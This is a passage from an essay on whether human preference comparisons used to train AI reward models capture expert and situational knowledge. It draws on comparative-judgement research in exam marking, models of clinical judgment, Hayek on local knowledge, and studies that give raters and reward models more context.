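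Kelly and colleagues also examine the psychology behind the method. Its advocates often quote the psychologist Donald Laming, who held that every judgment is a comparison of one thing with another. They usually omit his further view that these comparisons are "little better than ordinal" and that people without an objective basis for comparing can be swayed by the slightest suggestion. Thurstone worked with things a person can take in almost at once, such as short statements and samples of handwriting. An examiner comparing two long essays, however, has to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on a private standard, which the comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

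Jones and Inglis replied in a blog post because the journal doesn't publish responses to its articles. They agree that intrinsic validity would be a poor basis for reforming examinations, but object to being cited as believing in it. They ask why they would have run so many validation studies if they had thought the method was intrinsically valid. In *Validity objections to comparative judgement*, Jones accepts the criticism about discarded judges and would remove only those who judged carelessly or in bad faith. He welcomes the critique in general, noting that advocates like himself have written most of the research.

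Kelly and her co-authors say that nobody has made the case that people are better at comparing than at giving marks. Jones has a strong answer on this point. He cites a study of secondary school pupils who assessed one another's work, in which reliability averaged −0.02 for absolute judgments and 0.86 for comparative scores. The pupils could apparently agree on which answers were better without agreeing at all on what deserved a high mark. However, comparative scores combine many decisions about each piece of work, so some of this difference may come from the number of judgments rather than from comparing.

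### Is it the comparing that helps?

Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, separated these two explanations. They used 150 essays from a 2014 English Language GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. One group of examiners had compared the essays in pairs, and 17 others had each marked all 150 in the ordinary way. Benton and Gallacher used the marks to make artificial comparisons. If an examiner in the first group had compared essay 131 with essay 20, for example, they looked up the marks that one of the 17 had given those two essays and recorded the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They fitted the same statistical model to the real and the artificial comparisons, then checked how well the scores from each matched the pupils' other English results.

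| How the essays got their scores | Judgments per essay | Estimated examiner time per essay | Correlation with English Language coursework | Correlation with English Literature GCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner's mark | 1 | 7 minutes | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average of two marks | 2 | 14 minutes | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 minutes | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Artificial comparisons made from marks | 13.4 | 94 minutes | 0.56 | 0.65 |
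| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 minutes | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Real comparisons did better than a single mark but no better overall than comparisons reconstructed from marks. Benton and Gallacher conclude that the benefit comes from collecting many judgments and combining them well. Putting two essays side by side did not seem to improve the judgments. The real comparisons took about as long as marking every essay three times, but predicted about as well as marking it twice. In another version, software chose the pairs as it went along. This version had a reported reliability of 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairs, yet it predicted the other results less well, so some of the high reliability figures for comparisons are inflated.

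In *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, Gill (2022) looked at single decisions in 20 sets of comparisons from earlier trials. For each pair, he asked whether the examiner's choice or the original marks better matched the two candidates' results on other papers in the same subject. The marks did better in 16 of the 20 sets. In one English Language exercise, the correlation was 0.66 for decisions based on marks and 0.57 for examiners' choices.

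These results count against the view that a mark scheme gets in the way of an examiner's judgment. If it did, freeing examiners from it should have improved their decisions. But both studies compared those decisions with results that also came from marking. If examiners comparing essays noticed an originality that no mark scheme rewards, their choices would depart from the pupils' other marks, and the analysis would count the departure as error. Bramley raises this possibility about Gill's findings and says that further research is under way. Examiners also use tacit judgment when they apply a mark scheme, so the studies compare two ways of recording it.

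It is also uncertain whether examiners put their mark schemes aside when asked to compare. In *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, Leech and Chambers (2022) watched ten experienced markers rank packs of four physical education GCSE scripts by overall performance and asked them to think aloud. The judges had the mark scheme for reference but were explicitly told not to re-mark the scripts. Seven consulted it as they worked. Three marked the scripts in full and added up the totals, and one of these three never compared the scripts with each other. Only one judge worked purely from an overall impression, and the other six mixed marking with overall impressions.

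The exam paper consisted largely of short questions with right and wrong answers, which makes it tempting to add up marks, and judges of long essays may behave differently. But the rankings alone wouldn't have revealed what the observers saw, because a judge who weighs up a whole script and a judge who adds up marks can submit the same ranking. Asking people to choose therefore lets them use all their skill but doesn't ensure that they do. A rater who privately checks AI replies for length, bullet points and an apology can likewise make the same choices as one who considers each reply as a whole.

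When examiners choose quickly, they may also rely on considerations they would be embarrassed to write down. Bramley compares these choices to first impressions of people, which are fast, holistic and often prejudiced. In experiments, examiners penalized a blank space more than a wrong answer, although both earn nothing under a mark scheme. But Benton and Gallacher tested the common worry that comparisons favor long essays, and found that length affected comparisons no more than it affected marks.

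### Statistical models of expert judges

A reward model is a statistical model of the people who made the comparisons, and psychologists were building statistical models of people's judgments long before anyone trained a chatbot. Paul Hoffman's *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960) proposed describing a clinician's judgments with an equation that weights each piece of information. He called this description "paramorphic" because the equation might reproduce the judgments without describing the thinking behind them.

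In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg tested the accuracy of such equations. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists and trainees had each used 861 patients' scores on a personality questionnaire to judge how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each judge's decisions without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The equations were slightly more accurate than the judges, with an average correlation with the diagnoses of 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the judges.

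A model of a judge can outperform the judge because people are inconsistent. A psychologist may give a certain score great weight in the morning and overlook it late in the afternoon, while the equation applies the average weight every time. Colin Camerer reviewed the research in 1981 and concluded that replacing judges with models of themselves brings a small improvement under almost any realistic conditions. This is encouraging for RLHF, because a reward model fitted to all the nurse's choices may be more consistent than she is, even if she chooses badly in a few comparisons at the end of a double shift.

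The equations may not have captured anything the psychologists couldn't say. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan (1974), in *Linear Models in Decision Making*, tried equations with random weights, fixing only whether each score should count for or against a diagnosis. On Goldberg's data these reached a correlation of 0.30, and an equation with equal weights reached 0.34. Most of the useful knowledge was about which scores matter and in which direction, and a psychologist could have stated that.

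Models of this kind also tend to miss rare events that should change their predictions. Paul Meehl illustrated this in the 1950s with a man who goes to the cinema every week. An equation based on his habits predicts that he will go again even if he has just broken his leg, because broken legs are too rare for the equation to include. Anyone who heard about the injury would expect him to stay home.

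The nurse would notice such a fact at once. Suppose a user asks why her father has become so drowsy and mentions that he wears a fentanyl patch and sleeps under an electric blanket. Heat makes the skin absorb the drug faster, which can cause a fatal overdose. The nurse would choose whichever reply pointed this out, however clumsily it was written. There might be only one such case in 10,000 comparisons, too few to change the reward model's parameters much. A reward model has an advantage over Goldberg's equations because it starts as a language model whose training data probably covered fentanyl patches. But as with the morphine overdose, it may still give that knowledge too little weight against a reply's warmth and organization.

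### What a language model found in tutors' replies

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test comparing what experts show with what they say. It concerns mathematics tutoring for children in the first five grades. An earlier project had collected short online conversations that end with a pupil's mistake, along with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. In one conversation, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the pupil says he has ten left. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point, while the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

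The earlier project had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step procedure: work out the type of error, pick a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with both replies to each, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. This gave them a second set of instructions, based on what the experts did rather than what they said about their work.

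In the first study, GPT-4o used each set of instructions to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful they were, how caring they were and how human they sounded. Replies based on the instructions drawn from conversations scored 0.246 points higher on average than those based on the interview instructions. GPT-4o had also written instructions without seeing any conversations, and these did about as well as the interview version, so the higher scores seem to have come from the examples.

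In the second study, which used people, Cho and her co-authors recruited novices online and had each reply to five mistakes; 456 novices remained after exclusions. Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts on the average of usefulness and caring. The gap was 0.43 with the interview procedure and disappeared (−0.09) with the instructions from the conversations, a difference of 0.517 points between the two kinds of guidance.

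The details support a more modest reading than that of Cho and colleagues, who take this as confirmation that experts know more than they can tell. The two kinds of guidance did not differ significantly in usefulness in either study. The clearest gains were in how caring the replies were, probably largely because of one instruction, to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. About 60 per cent of the replies written under this guidance opened with something like "Great job". The interviewed experts had mentioned encouragement too, but the procedure listed it among ten or so strategies, where a novice could easily miss it. That looks like a poorly organized summary of what the experts said, which is weak evidence that they were unable to say it. In a further test, general tutoring tips from two college websites scored about as well overall as the instructions from the conversations, though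 worse on usefulness.

The scoring is another weak point. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies, and their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Scoring with models from two other companies gave similar results. But GPT-4o scored the experts' own replies only about 0.04 points above replies it wrote without guidance, and well below those it wrote with the instructions from the conversations. Either the instructions made GPT-4o a better tutor than the people they came from, or the scoring gives more weight to things like encouragement than expert teachers do. If the second explanation is right, the study provides little evidence about whether anyone captured the experts' knowledge.

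The conversations resemble preference data in that each mistake comes with a better and a worse reply. But the experts wrote the better reply themselves rather than comparing the two, so they could include ideas that nobody had offered them. An expert choosing between "Good try, plus one point" and "Not quite, try again" could have picked the less bad reply, but the drawing of the cookies would not have appeared in the data.

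## Hayek's knowledge of particular circumstances, and why a comparison is not a price

Even if the hospice nurse wrote the reply herself, she wouldn't know what was wrong with the father, though the user might. Hayek based his case against central economic planning on knowledge of this kind, which people have because of where they happen to be. He also explained how prices let people use it without reporting it to anyone. Preference comparisons likewise turn many people's choices into numbers, so a developer might hope that they also put this knowledge to use without anyone having to report it.

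### What a planning board cannot collect

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could have that information. If somebody knew every available resource and everything people wanted, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic. But each person knows only a little of this, and people's beliefs often contradict each other.

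Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose the right experts. He was more interested in everyday knowledge of particular circumstances. A shipper makes a living by finding cargo for tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty, an estate agent knows which opportunities are open this week, and a factory manager knows that one of his machines is idle. A scientist could not discover these facts as general rules, and most of them soon become useless, as knowledge of a steamer's empty hold does once it sails.

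Reporting such facts as statistics wouldn't help, because a statistician has to treat different things as the same to count them. A figure for the spare cargo space in a port includes space on a ship leaving for Lisbon tonight and on a ship waiting for a new propeller, but a merchant with wool to send to Lisbon can use only the first. Hayek concluded that a planner who relies on statistics must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". Preference comparisons can lump cases together in the same way. The question about the father might come from the son of a man dying of cancer or the daughter of a man with an abscessed tooth, and the reward model gives answer B the same score for both.

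Much of this knowledge is easy to put into words, unlike the knowledge that interested Polanyi. The user could type "he has pancreatic cancer and the hospice visits twice a week", and the shipper could tell a ministry about the empty hold. But the ministry doesn't know to ask, and by the time it has processed the form, the ship has gone. Collins's relational tacit knowledge, such as the right way to mount a laser's capacitor, is also easy to state. An interviewer needs to learn it only once, but she would have to ask about particular circumstances in every new case.

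Hayek's kind of knowledge and Polanyi's overlap. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes the local knowledge in Hayek's argument as often tacit, and Hayek later wrote about skills that people could not recite in detail or "report to a government agency". The distinction still matters for training AI because the remedies differ. A developer has a reason to ask the nurse to choose between responses when she can't explain her judgment. But no number of her choices will supply a diagnosis that the user could state but hasn't, so someone has to ask the user for it.

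### Knowledge that exists only after someone acts

The remark about government agencies comes from *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), the English translation of his 1968 lecture. In it, he called competition a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. He thought market competition, like a race or a poetry prize, would be pointless if people knew the winner beforehand.

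Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* illustrates this with the Sony Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, however portable it was. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched it anyway in 1979, and people came to want one partly because it existed. No survey could have collected a preference that nobody had yet. Families make similar discoveries on a small scale. Perhaps nobody, including the doctor, knows whether the father will eat with his granddaughter beside him until she tries sitting there.

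Hayek admitted that he couldn't test how well competition works in the cases where it is most useful. Nobody has a list of the facts to be discovered, so nobody can count how many competition misses. He relied instead on history, which he thought showed that societies using competition discover more than others. Single successes such as the Walkman add little evidence, since people forget most of the products that failed.

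### How a shortage of tin spreads

In Hayek's best-known example, a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. Only a few people know which. Manufacturers who are short of tin bid for other people's supplies, and the price rises.

A canning company on another continent now has to pay more for tin. Its manager doesn't know why, but suppose she knows that her customers will accept peaches in glass jars and won't accept sardines in them. She moves the peaches to glass and keeps buying tin for the sardines. Her orders raise the price of glass slightly, and a brewery that was undecided between bottles and barrels chooses barrels. The peaches and the brewery are invented, but Hayek described the same chain, in which a shortage of tin affects all its uses, then its substitutes, then the substitutes for those. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly,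 though nobody has ordered them to and perhaps only a handful know the cause.

Hayek compared the price system to telecommunications, but the canner doesn't send what she knows about her customers to anyone. The price gives her only what she lacked, a measure of how scarce tin has become compared with the other things she could buy, and she uses both to make the decision herself.

Prices do this imperfectly. Hayek noted that they work less well as they become more rigid, and that people's adjustments are probably never perfect. Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* adds that prices reflect only decisions to buy or sell, so they omit much of what people know and want. Someone who needs tin badly but can't afford any has no effect on its price.

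### The canner's choice and the rater's

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces RLHF to revealed preference theory, in which economists infer what people value from what they choose. The paper lists several assumptions on which the approach depends, including that preferences adequately represent human values. Even if that assumption holds, the conditions under which people choose still matter, and these are very different for a canner and a rater.

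The canner buys tin for her own business and knows what she needs it for, while a rater chooses on behalf of a stranger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained model follows an implicit rule for combining their views rather than society's preferences. Markets don't represent everyone equally either, because people with more money have more influence. Hayek conceded that markets often satisfy needs that most people would rank as less important before more important ones.

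When the canner buys tin, she also gives up something else she could have had, so her purchases show roughly how much she values the tin. A rater gives up nothing by choosing one answer over the other. The Bradley–Terry model can only infer the gap between two answers from how often people choose each one. If nine out of ten raters prefer one reply, the model estimates a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, whether that reply has a tidier layout or spots an overdose.

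The canner also bears the consequences of a bad decision, since she loses customers if her jars break. Cosmos Institute describes a bank manager who senses something wrong when a business owner asks to extend a loan, and argues that she is so attentive partly because a mistake could hurt her. The nurse never learns what happened to the father, but this matters less for her than for a rater without her experience, because she learned to judge in a job where mistakes had consequences. Having a stake can also distort judgment. The bank manager might refuse a good loan to protect her reputation.

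If the canner dislikes the price of tin, she can try another supplier, switch to aluminum or give up on peaches. The nurse can choose only answer A or answer B, even if she knows a better way to begin. The language model keeps producing new answers during training, and raters can sometimes recognize a good one that nobody would have thought to request. This allows some discovery, but it is limited because the model generates the options and the raters never see what follows from them.

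The canner also learns of mistakes quickly, because unsold jars pile up in the warehouse within weeks. Hayek thought such disappointments brought people's plans into line with one another, and compared the process to negative feedback, in which a system corrects itself by responding to its own errors. If the nurse misjudges a reply, she usually hears nothing about it. The developer may learn about the problem from tests or users' complaints, but then has to collect new comparisons and retrain the model.

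The largest difference is in who makes the later decisions. The canner decides for herself what to do about the price of tin. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes RLHF and related methods as compressing people's preferences into a single, universally applicable score, which the developer uses to train one model that answers everybody. Hayek wrote that even a planner who knew everything would need to give each resource a numerical index of its importance to the whole plan. A reward model's scores are closer to that index than to a market price, because the developer uses them to decide how the model should behave.

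### What a trained model can learn from the user

A price leaves out reasons, like a comparison, and Hayek considered this a strength. The canner should use less tin whether its price rose because a mine closed or because demand grew. She might want to know more before buying an expensive machine for filling jars, since the mine could reopen next month, but for everyday purchases the price is enough. Comparisons can work the same way for faults like a cold tone, which a model should avoid whatever the father's illness. They work badly when the right answer depends on the reason for the preference. If the nurse assumes the father is dying, and so prefers a reply about no longer pressing him to eat, the reward model is trained on her preference but not on her assumption.

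However, a developer may not need to know the father's condition in advance. In Answer B, the model asks whether he was already ill. If raters consistently prefer replies that ask good questions, the model can learn to ask them, and the user can supply the facts while they are still current. Hayek objected to plans that required a central authority to gather knowledge of everyone's circumstances first. Here the developer needs only a general skill, which is closer to the expert knowledge he was willing to leave to a panel. A model used this way does resemble a price, because it gives users something they lacked and lets them combine it with what they know to decide what to do.

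This is the best answer to the Hayekian objection, but it depends on users mentioning the right facts. Gogoll describes a software developer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after users delete it, but who thinks of this as a technical compromise and doesn't see a privacy problem. Gogoll argues that ethically relevant knowledge in software companies, unlike knowledge about efficiency, has no equivalent of the price system to bring it together. Users can also overlook the importance of what they know. The user may know that the father started a new medicine last week but not connect it with his appetite.

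Cosmos Institute retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner about this kind of oversight. A mother with a teething child pays a salesman five dollars for a toy, then finds it is marbles in a plastic container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but hadn't thought to use them. A model that asked about new medicines could help the user more than any price could. Whether training produces such a model depends on whether raters notice and reward the question. Developers can help by adding context to prompts or collecting feedback from users afterwards.

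### The argument that AI makes local knowledge portable

Some economists think AI weakens Hayek's argument more directly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter prepared for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, that AI can turn much local knowledge into data that a head office can store and copy, and can process far more of this data than human managers can. Walmart's headquarters, for example, uses detailed sales records to track stock and customers' tastes that once only a local shopkeeper would have known. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies was already using a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

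Their model has a head office and two local managers, who could be running cafés. A café is productive only with its manager's local knowledge. Everyone decides how much effort to invest, such as time learning what the neighborhood likes to eat, and no contract can fully specify that effort in advance. Afterwards they divide the proceeds according to what each person adds to the groups that could have formed. People invest more when they expect to keep more of the return.

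If the manager can't pass on her local knowledge, she should own the café. Owning it wouldn't give the head office any more reason to invest, because it couldn't run the café without her. The manager would have more reason to invest as the owner, since she could carry on alone if negotiations failed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's conclusion.

If AI makes the knowledge transferable, the answer depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when the head office runs both cafés together instead of working with hers alone. The second, α, is the fraction of that effort's value she could get without the head office. Leaving out the part that is the same in both cases, her incentive is proportional to λ/6 if the head office owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns her own. The head office also invests more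 when it is the owner, so central ownership is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

If the manager could get 20 per cent of the value on her own, running the cafés together would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

A second version allows for a head office that can't keep track of every café. With N similar cafés, of which it can handle only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

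With 100 cafés and the same 20 per cent, λ has to exceed about 6 if the head office can handle 20 of them, but only about 1.2 if AI lets it handle all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that rare situations, unusual personal preferences and periods of rapid change favor local decisions, but they expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

### Replies to the NBER argument

The formulas assume that once knowledge becomes transferable, the head office gets all of it. In *Context Engineering*, the blogger cpwalker, who works on AI for lawyers, objects that the formulas treat writing knowledge down as all-or-nothing, lossless and free. For example, a startup might accept risky contract terms for three years to close deals. An AI model given all those contracts would mistake the terms for the company's normal standards, and only a lawyer who was there could say which ones to ignore.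 cpwalker suggests multiplying the gains from central control by a quality factor. If only half of the gain survived, the threshold in the two-café example would rise from 1.6 to 2.2, making central control harder to justify but not ruling it out.

cpwalker takes seriously the possibility that experts could train their judgment directly into a model, which is what the nurse's comparisons are for. The objection is that such knowledge is frozen at the time of training. This is a reasonable price to pay for professional skill that changes slowly, but it makes training a poor way to supply facts about a particular patient.

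Cosmos Institute objects that somebody decides what to record before any AI sees the data. A bank might keep the transcript of the manager's meeting, the business's accounts and the outcome of the loan, but not the handshake or the pauses, and more computing power can't recover those. Montreal Economic Institute's *markets and machines* makes the more general point that the data a planner needs don't exist in the form the planner imagines. Better sensors would answer part of the first objection, but would not help with preferences that people form only after trying something, as with the Walkman.

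AI systems might make such discoveries by acting themselves. *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) argues that events are already disproving the claim that AI can't display entrepreneurial judgment. An AI agent that launched a product and watched it sell would be learning as Morita did, but from buyers who spent their own money, not from raters. Walmart's sales records, which are among the best evidence in the NBER chapter, also come from buyers spending their own money. They show that a company can centralize knowledge that markets have already produced, which is weaker support for collecting knowledge through preference comparisons.

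AI could also move knowledge away from the center. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, notes that a head office has its own tacit knowledge, for instance about marketing and supply chains. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as a large chain does and might no longer need the chain. He also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. His restaurant argument fits the father's case well, since a family with a chatbot at three in the morning may get some of the nurse's judgment without her present.

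Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) likewise predicts millions of AI agents that buy and sell for themselves, rather than one AI in charge of everything. These agents would be less independent than they look if many of them ran on the same trained model, because they would share the mistakes of its reward model.

Some developers want to decentralize training as well. Thinking Machines Lab's *The Future Worth Building Is Human* cites Hayek in arguing that gathering knowledge for one centralized intelligence runs into the same problem as central planning, though it makes an exception for fields such as chess and mathematics. In July 2026 the company released the full weights of its model, the numbers that training produces, so that other people could adapt it (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). A hospice could retrain such a model on its own nurses' comparisons, and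 update it when their views changed, but each user would still have to tell the model what was wrong with their father.

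## What is lost when the prompt arrives without its situation

A rater needs those facts too but rarely gets them. When the hospice nurse compares two replies about the father, she sees the question, the replies, her instructions and perhaps some earlier messages. She doesn't know who is asking, why tonight, what the family has already tried or what they will do after reading the answer.

Many prompts leave this much open. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, had GPT-4o label 3,580 prompts from five collections that researchers use to test models, most of them from Arena's comparison website. It labelled 76 per cent as open-ended and 18 per cent as missing essential information, such as which league a question about "the best team in the league" refers to. Only 27 per cent had a specific answer that left little room for interpretation. (A prompt could get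 more than one label.)

### The situation a rater imagines

The rater has to fill in the missing situation herself before she can choose. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe this formally in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. A user has an intent, the prompt conveys part of it, and the rater infers the rest. They borrow the term "basic" from the economist Amartya Sen, who used it for value judgments that are supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Many comparisons, perhaps most, record judgments that are not basic, because some further fact would reverse them. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

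Suppose one reply tells the family that they can stop pressing food on the father, and another urges them to have a doctor see him today. Let u(z, y) be the value of reply y in situation z, and let p(z | x) be the probability that someone who writes prompt x is in that situation. A rater who weighs up the possibilities values a reply at

u(x, y) = Σ p(z | x) · u(z, y)

where the sum runs over the possible situations. Say the gentle reply is better by 2 points if the father is dying, and the urgent reply is better by 4 if he has a treatable infection. The hospice nurse, whose patients are nearly all dying, might put the chances at 80 to 20. She then prefers the gentle reply by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. An emergency nurse who thinks the chances are even prefers the urgent reply by 1 point. The two nurses agree completely about what each family would need, but they make opposite choices,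 and the dataset contains neither of their guesses.

Pitis and colleagues also show that the error in a judged preference can't exceed the sum of two parts: the error the judge would make even if she knew the true situation, and the difference that guessing the wrong situation makes. If the father has an infection and the nurse thinks he is dying, the first part may be zero while the second is 6 points, the distance from "urgent by 4" to "gentle by 2". More skill would reduce the first part, but only information about this father can remove the second.

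RLHF researchers noticed the problem early. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019), which had people pick the best of four continuations, reports that the researchers themselves found it hard to label consistently. It suggests designing less ambiguous labelling tasks.

### Giving raters the missing details

Malaviya and colleagues tried to make the task less ambiguous by filling in the user's situation. AI models drafted follow-up questions for each prompt, with possible answers, and GPT-4o picked one answer to each. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might be "Do you have high blood pressure?" and the answer might be yes. Prompts had about nine such details on average. People recruited online checked a sample and considered about 76 per cent of the questions important.

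Raters then compared answers from three pairs of models, all from 2024. In one condition neither the raters nor the models had the details, in another only the raters did, and in the last both did. Three people judged each of 100 prompts for every pair of models and every condition.

The researchers measured agreement as the share of the three raters who gave the majority verdict. Agreement was 66 to 71 per cent without the details, 71 to 75 per cent when only the raters had them, and 74 to 76 per cent when the models had them too. Only one of the six increases was statistically significant. A two-to-one split counts as 67 per cent on this measure, so raters still disagreed often. AI judges' agreement rose more reliably, by 3 to 11 points.

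The winning model sometimes changed. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model won according to the human majority. The rest were ties.

| Who had the details | GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 / 49 | 59 / 38 | 39 / 54 |
| Raters only | 41 / 51 | 46 / 36 | 37 / 50 |
| Raters and models | 53 / 33 | 56 / 24 | 49 / 34 |

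Human raters changed the winner only when the models also had the details while writing their answers. This suggests that GPT-4o and Gemma used the details better than their rivals did. It is weaker evidence that the raters had been choosing wrongly before, because the winner stayed the same when only the raters had the details. Each cell had fewer than 100 prompts, so a lead of 49 to 40 could also be chance. AI judges, however, changed the winner in all three pairs when only the judges had the details.

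Raters who had the details cited style, tone or length less often as reasons for their preferences. But they also had to check both answers against every detail before stating a preference, which alone could have drawn their attention away from style.

When nobody supplies a situation, the model also has to assume one. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers suited different users, and it rated them as better suited to people from Western cultures with middle or high incomes. Human ratings matched Gemini's moderately on culture (a correlation of 0.53) and weakly on income (0.28), so the finding is tentative.

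Later studies describe a person to the rater. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a short persona before comparing two answers to a coding request. They were told to ignore correctness and judge which answer served that person better. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) had outsiders rate conversations as if they were the users, and collected the users' own ratings separately because nobody knew whether the two would match.

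People find it hard to take another person's perspective, even when they have that person's own words. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers reported in their own posts with the emotions that readers saw there. With emotions grouped into broad categories, the typical reader from the writer's own demographic group identified 60 per cent of what the writer had reported, and the typical reader from another group identified 56 per cent, so a shared background helped only slightly.

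### Whether the details affect the scores

Giving raters better context helps only if the reward model uses it. To test whether models do, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to build more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preferred answer. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A draft covering nutrition and history suits a student with a project for a nutrition class, while one covering sales and supply chains suits a student preparing for a business competition. When people judged a sample of 100 examples, they agreed with the intended answer at least 95 per cent of the time.

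Without context, every model scored about 50 per cent, as the design guarantees. An ordinary reward model built on Mistral 7B reached 87 per cent when the context stated a criterion, such as including verified nutritional facts, but only 75 per cent when the context described the student's circumstances and the model had to infer the criterion. Users often don't know which criteria follow from their circumstances. Extra training raised the two figures to 98 and 96 per cent, but the test examples were made in the same way as the training examples. On a separate dataset, it raised accuracy from 68 to 79 per cent.

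The ordinary model could also ignore context that should have overridden everything else. When the researchers told it that they were collecting bad examples and that poor answers should get higher ratings, its choice still matched the original human choice in 65 per cent of comparisons from Arena. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a finer test for reward models that personalize their scores from a user's earlier choices. The test reverses the user's preferences in those earlier choices, leaves the texts unchanged, and checks whether the model's prediction also reverses. A reward model that responds only to general quality would fail, even if it had looked accurate before.

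A user's earlier choices can stand in for some of the missing context. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo play five users, then infer each user's profile from 32 of their comparisons. Adding the inferred profiles raised the retrained reward model's agreement with the simulated users from 53 to 76 per cent, close to the 80 per cent it reached with the true profiles. This is promising for lasting traits, such as a taste for technical detail, but old comparisons can't reveal new events in a user's life, such as that their father stopped eating on Tuesday.

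Even a model that knows a user's lasting preferences has to judge when they apply. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, the assistant has a stored note that the user drinks only single-origin coffee brewed by hand, and the user asks it which coffee to get at a market stall. The user's wristband holds plenty of credit in one situation and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other. Claude Opus 5 got both situations right when choosing from four ready-made replies. When it wrote its own reply to the user with little credit, it said to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

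This was typical of the eight models. They chose suitable replies for both halves of 24 to 66 per cent of pairs, but wrote them for only 4 to 18 per cent. The scoring differed between the two tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. When writing their own replies, the models followed the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of pairs. The range hardly changed when Lu and colleagues counted only pairs on which the same model had chosen correctly. For GPT-6 Astra, a stricter instruction about when to apply preferences cut this rate from 71 to 54 per cent and raised the rate of fully suitable pairs from 18 to 27 per cent.

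An AI judge graded the written replies, and the researchers excluded any that offered one suggestion for each situation without choosing between them, although such a reply might sometimes be good advice. The difference between choosing and writing still matters for preference comparisons, because a comparison records only that someone recognized the better answer. Reinforcement learning is meant to close the gap between recognizing a good answer and writing one. If a reward model gave the urn a higher score whenever credit was short, training would make the language model more likely to recommend it. But the reward model can score the urn this way only if its input mentions the wristband.

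### Letting users do the judging

Users already know the situation behind their prompts, so developers could learn from them instead of from hired raters. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes this case, objecting that annotators supply "static, context-free judgments", whereas users reveal what they need while trying to get something done. In WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, about 27 per cent of users' messages repeated a request with a correction or clarification, rising to 83 per cent after the fifth turn. Only about 1 per cent expressed praise.

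One of their two methods turns these corrections into comparisons. If a user replied "We know he's dying, the hospice comes twice a week", a model would rewrite its answer accordingly, and training would treat the rewrite as chosen and the original as rejected. The other method summarizes a user's past conversations and uses a reward model to score new answers for someone who fits the summary. Both methods beat Jin and colleagues' baselines on personalization and on following instructions. But to avoid training on ChatGPT's outputs, the researchers replaced its answers with a Llama model's, so the training data pairs users' corrections with answers they never saw. The researchers also had to filter the data for quality.

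Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got mixed results from similar material. Training on answers rewritten to address users' complaints helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Their comparison of rewrites also shows how much a judge can miss without the complaint. A reward model preferred the answer written to address the complaint over a fresh answer 48 per cent of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19 per cent of the time when it wasn't.

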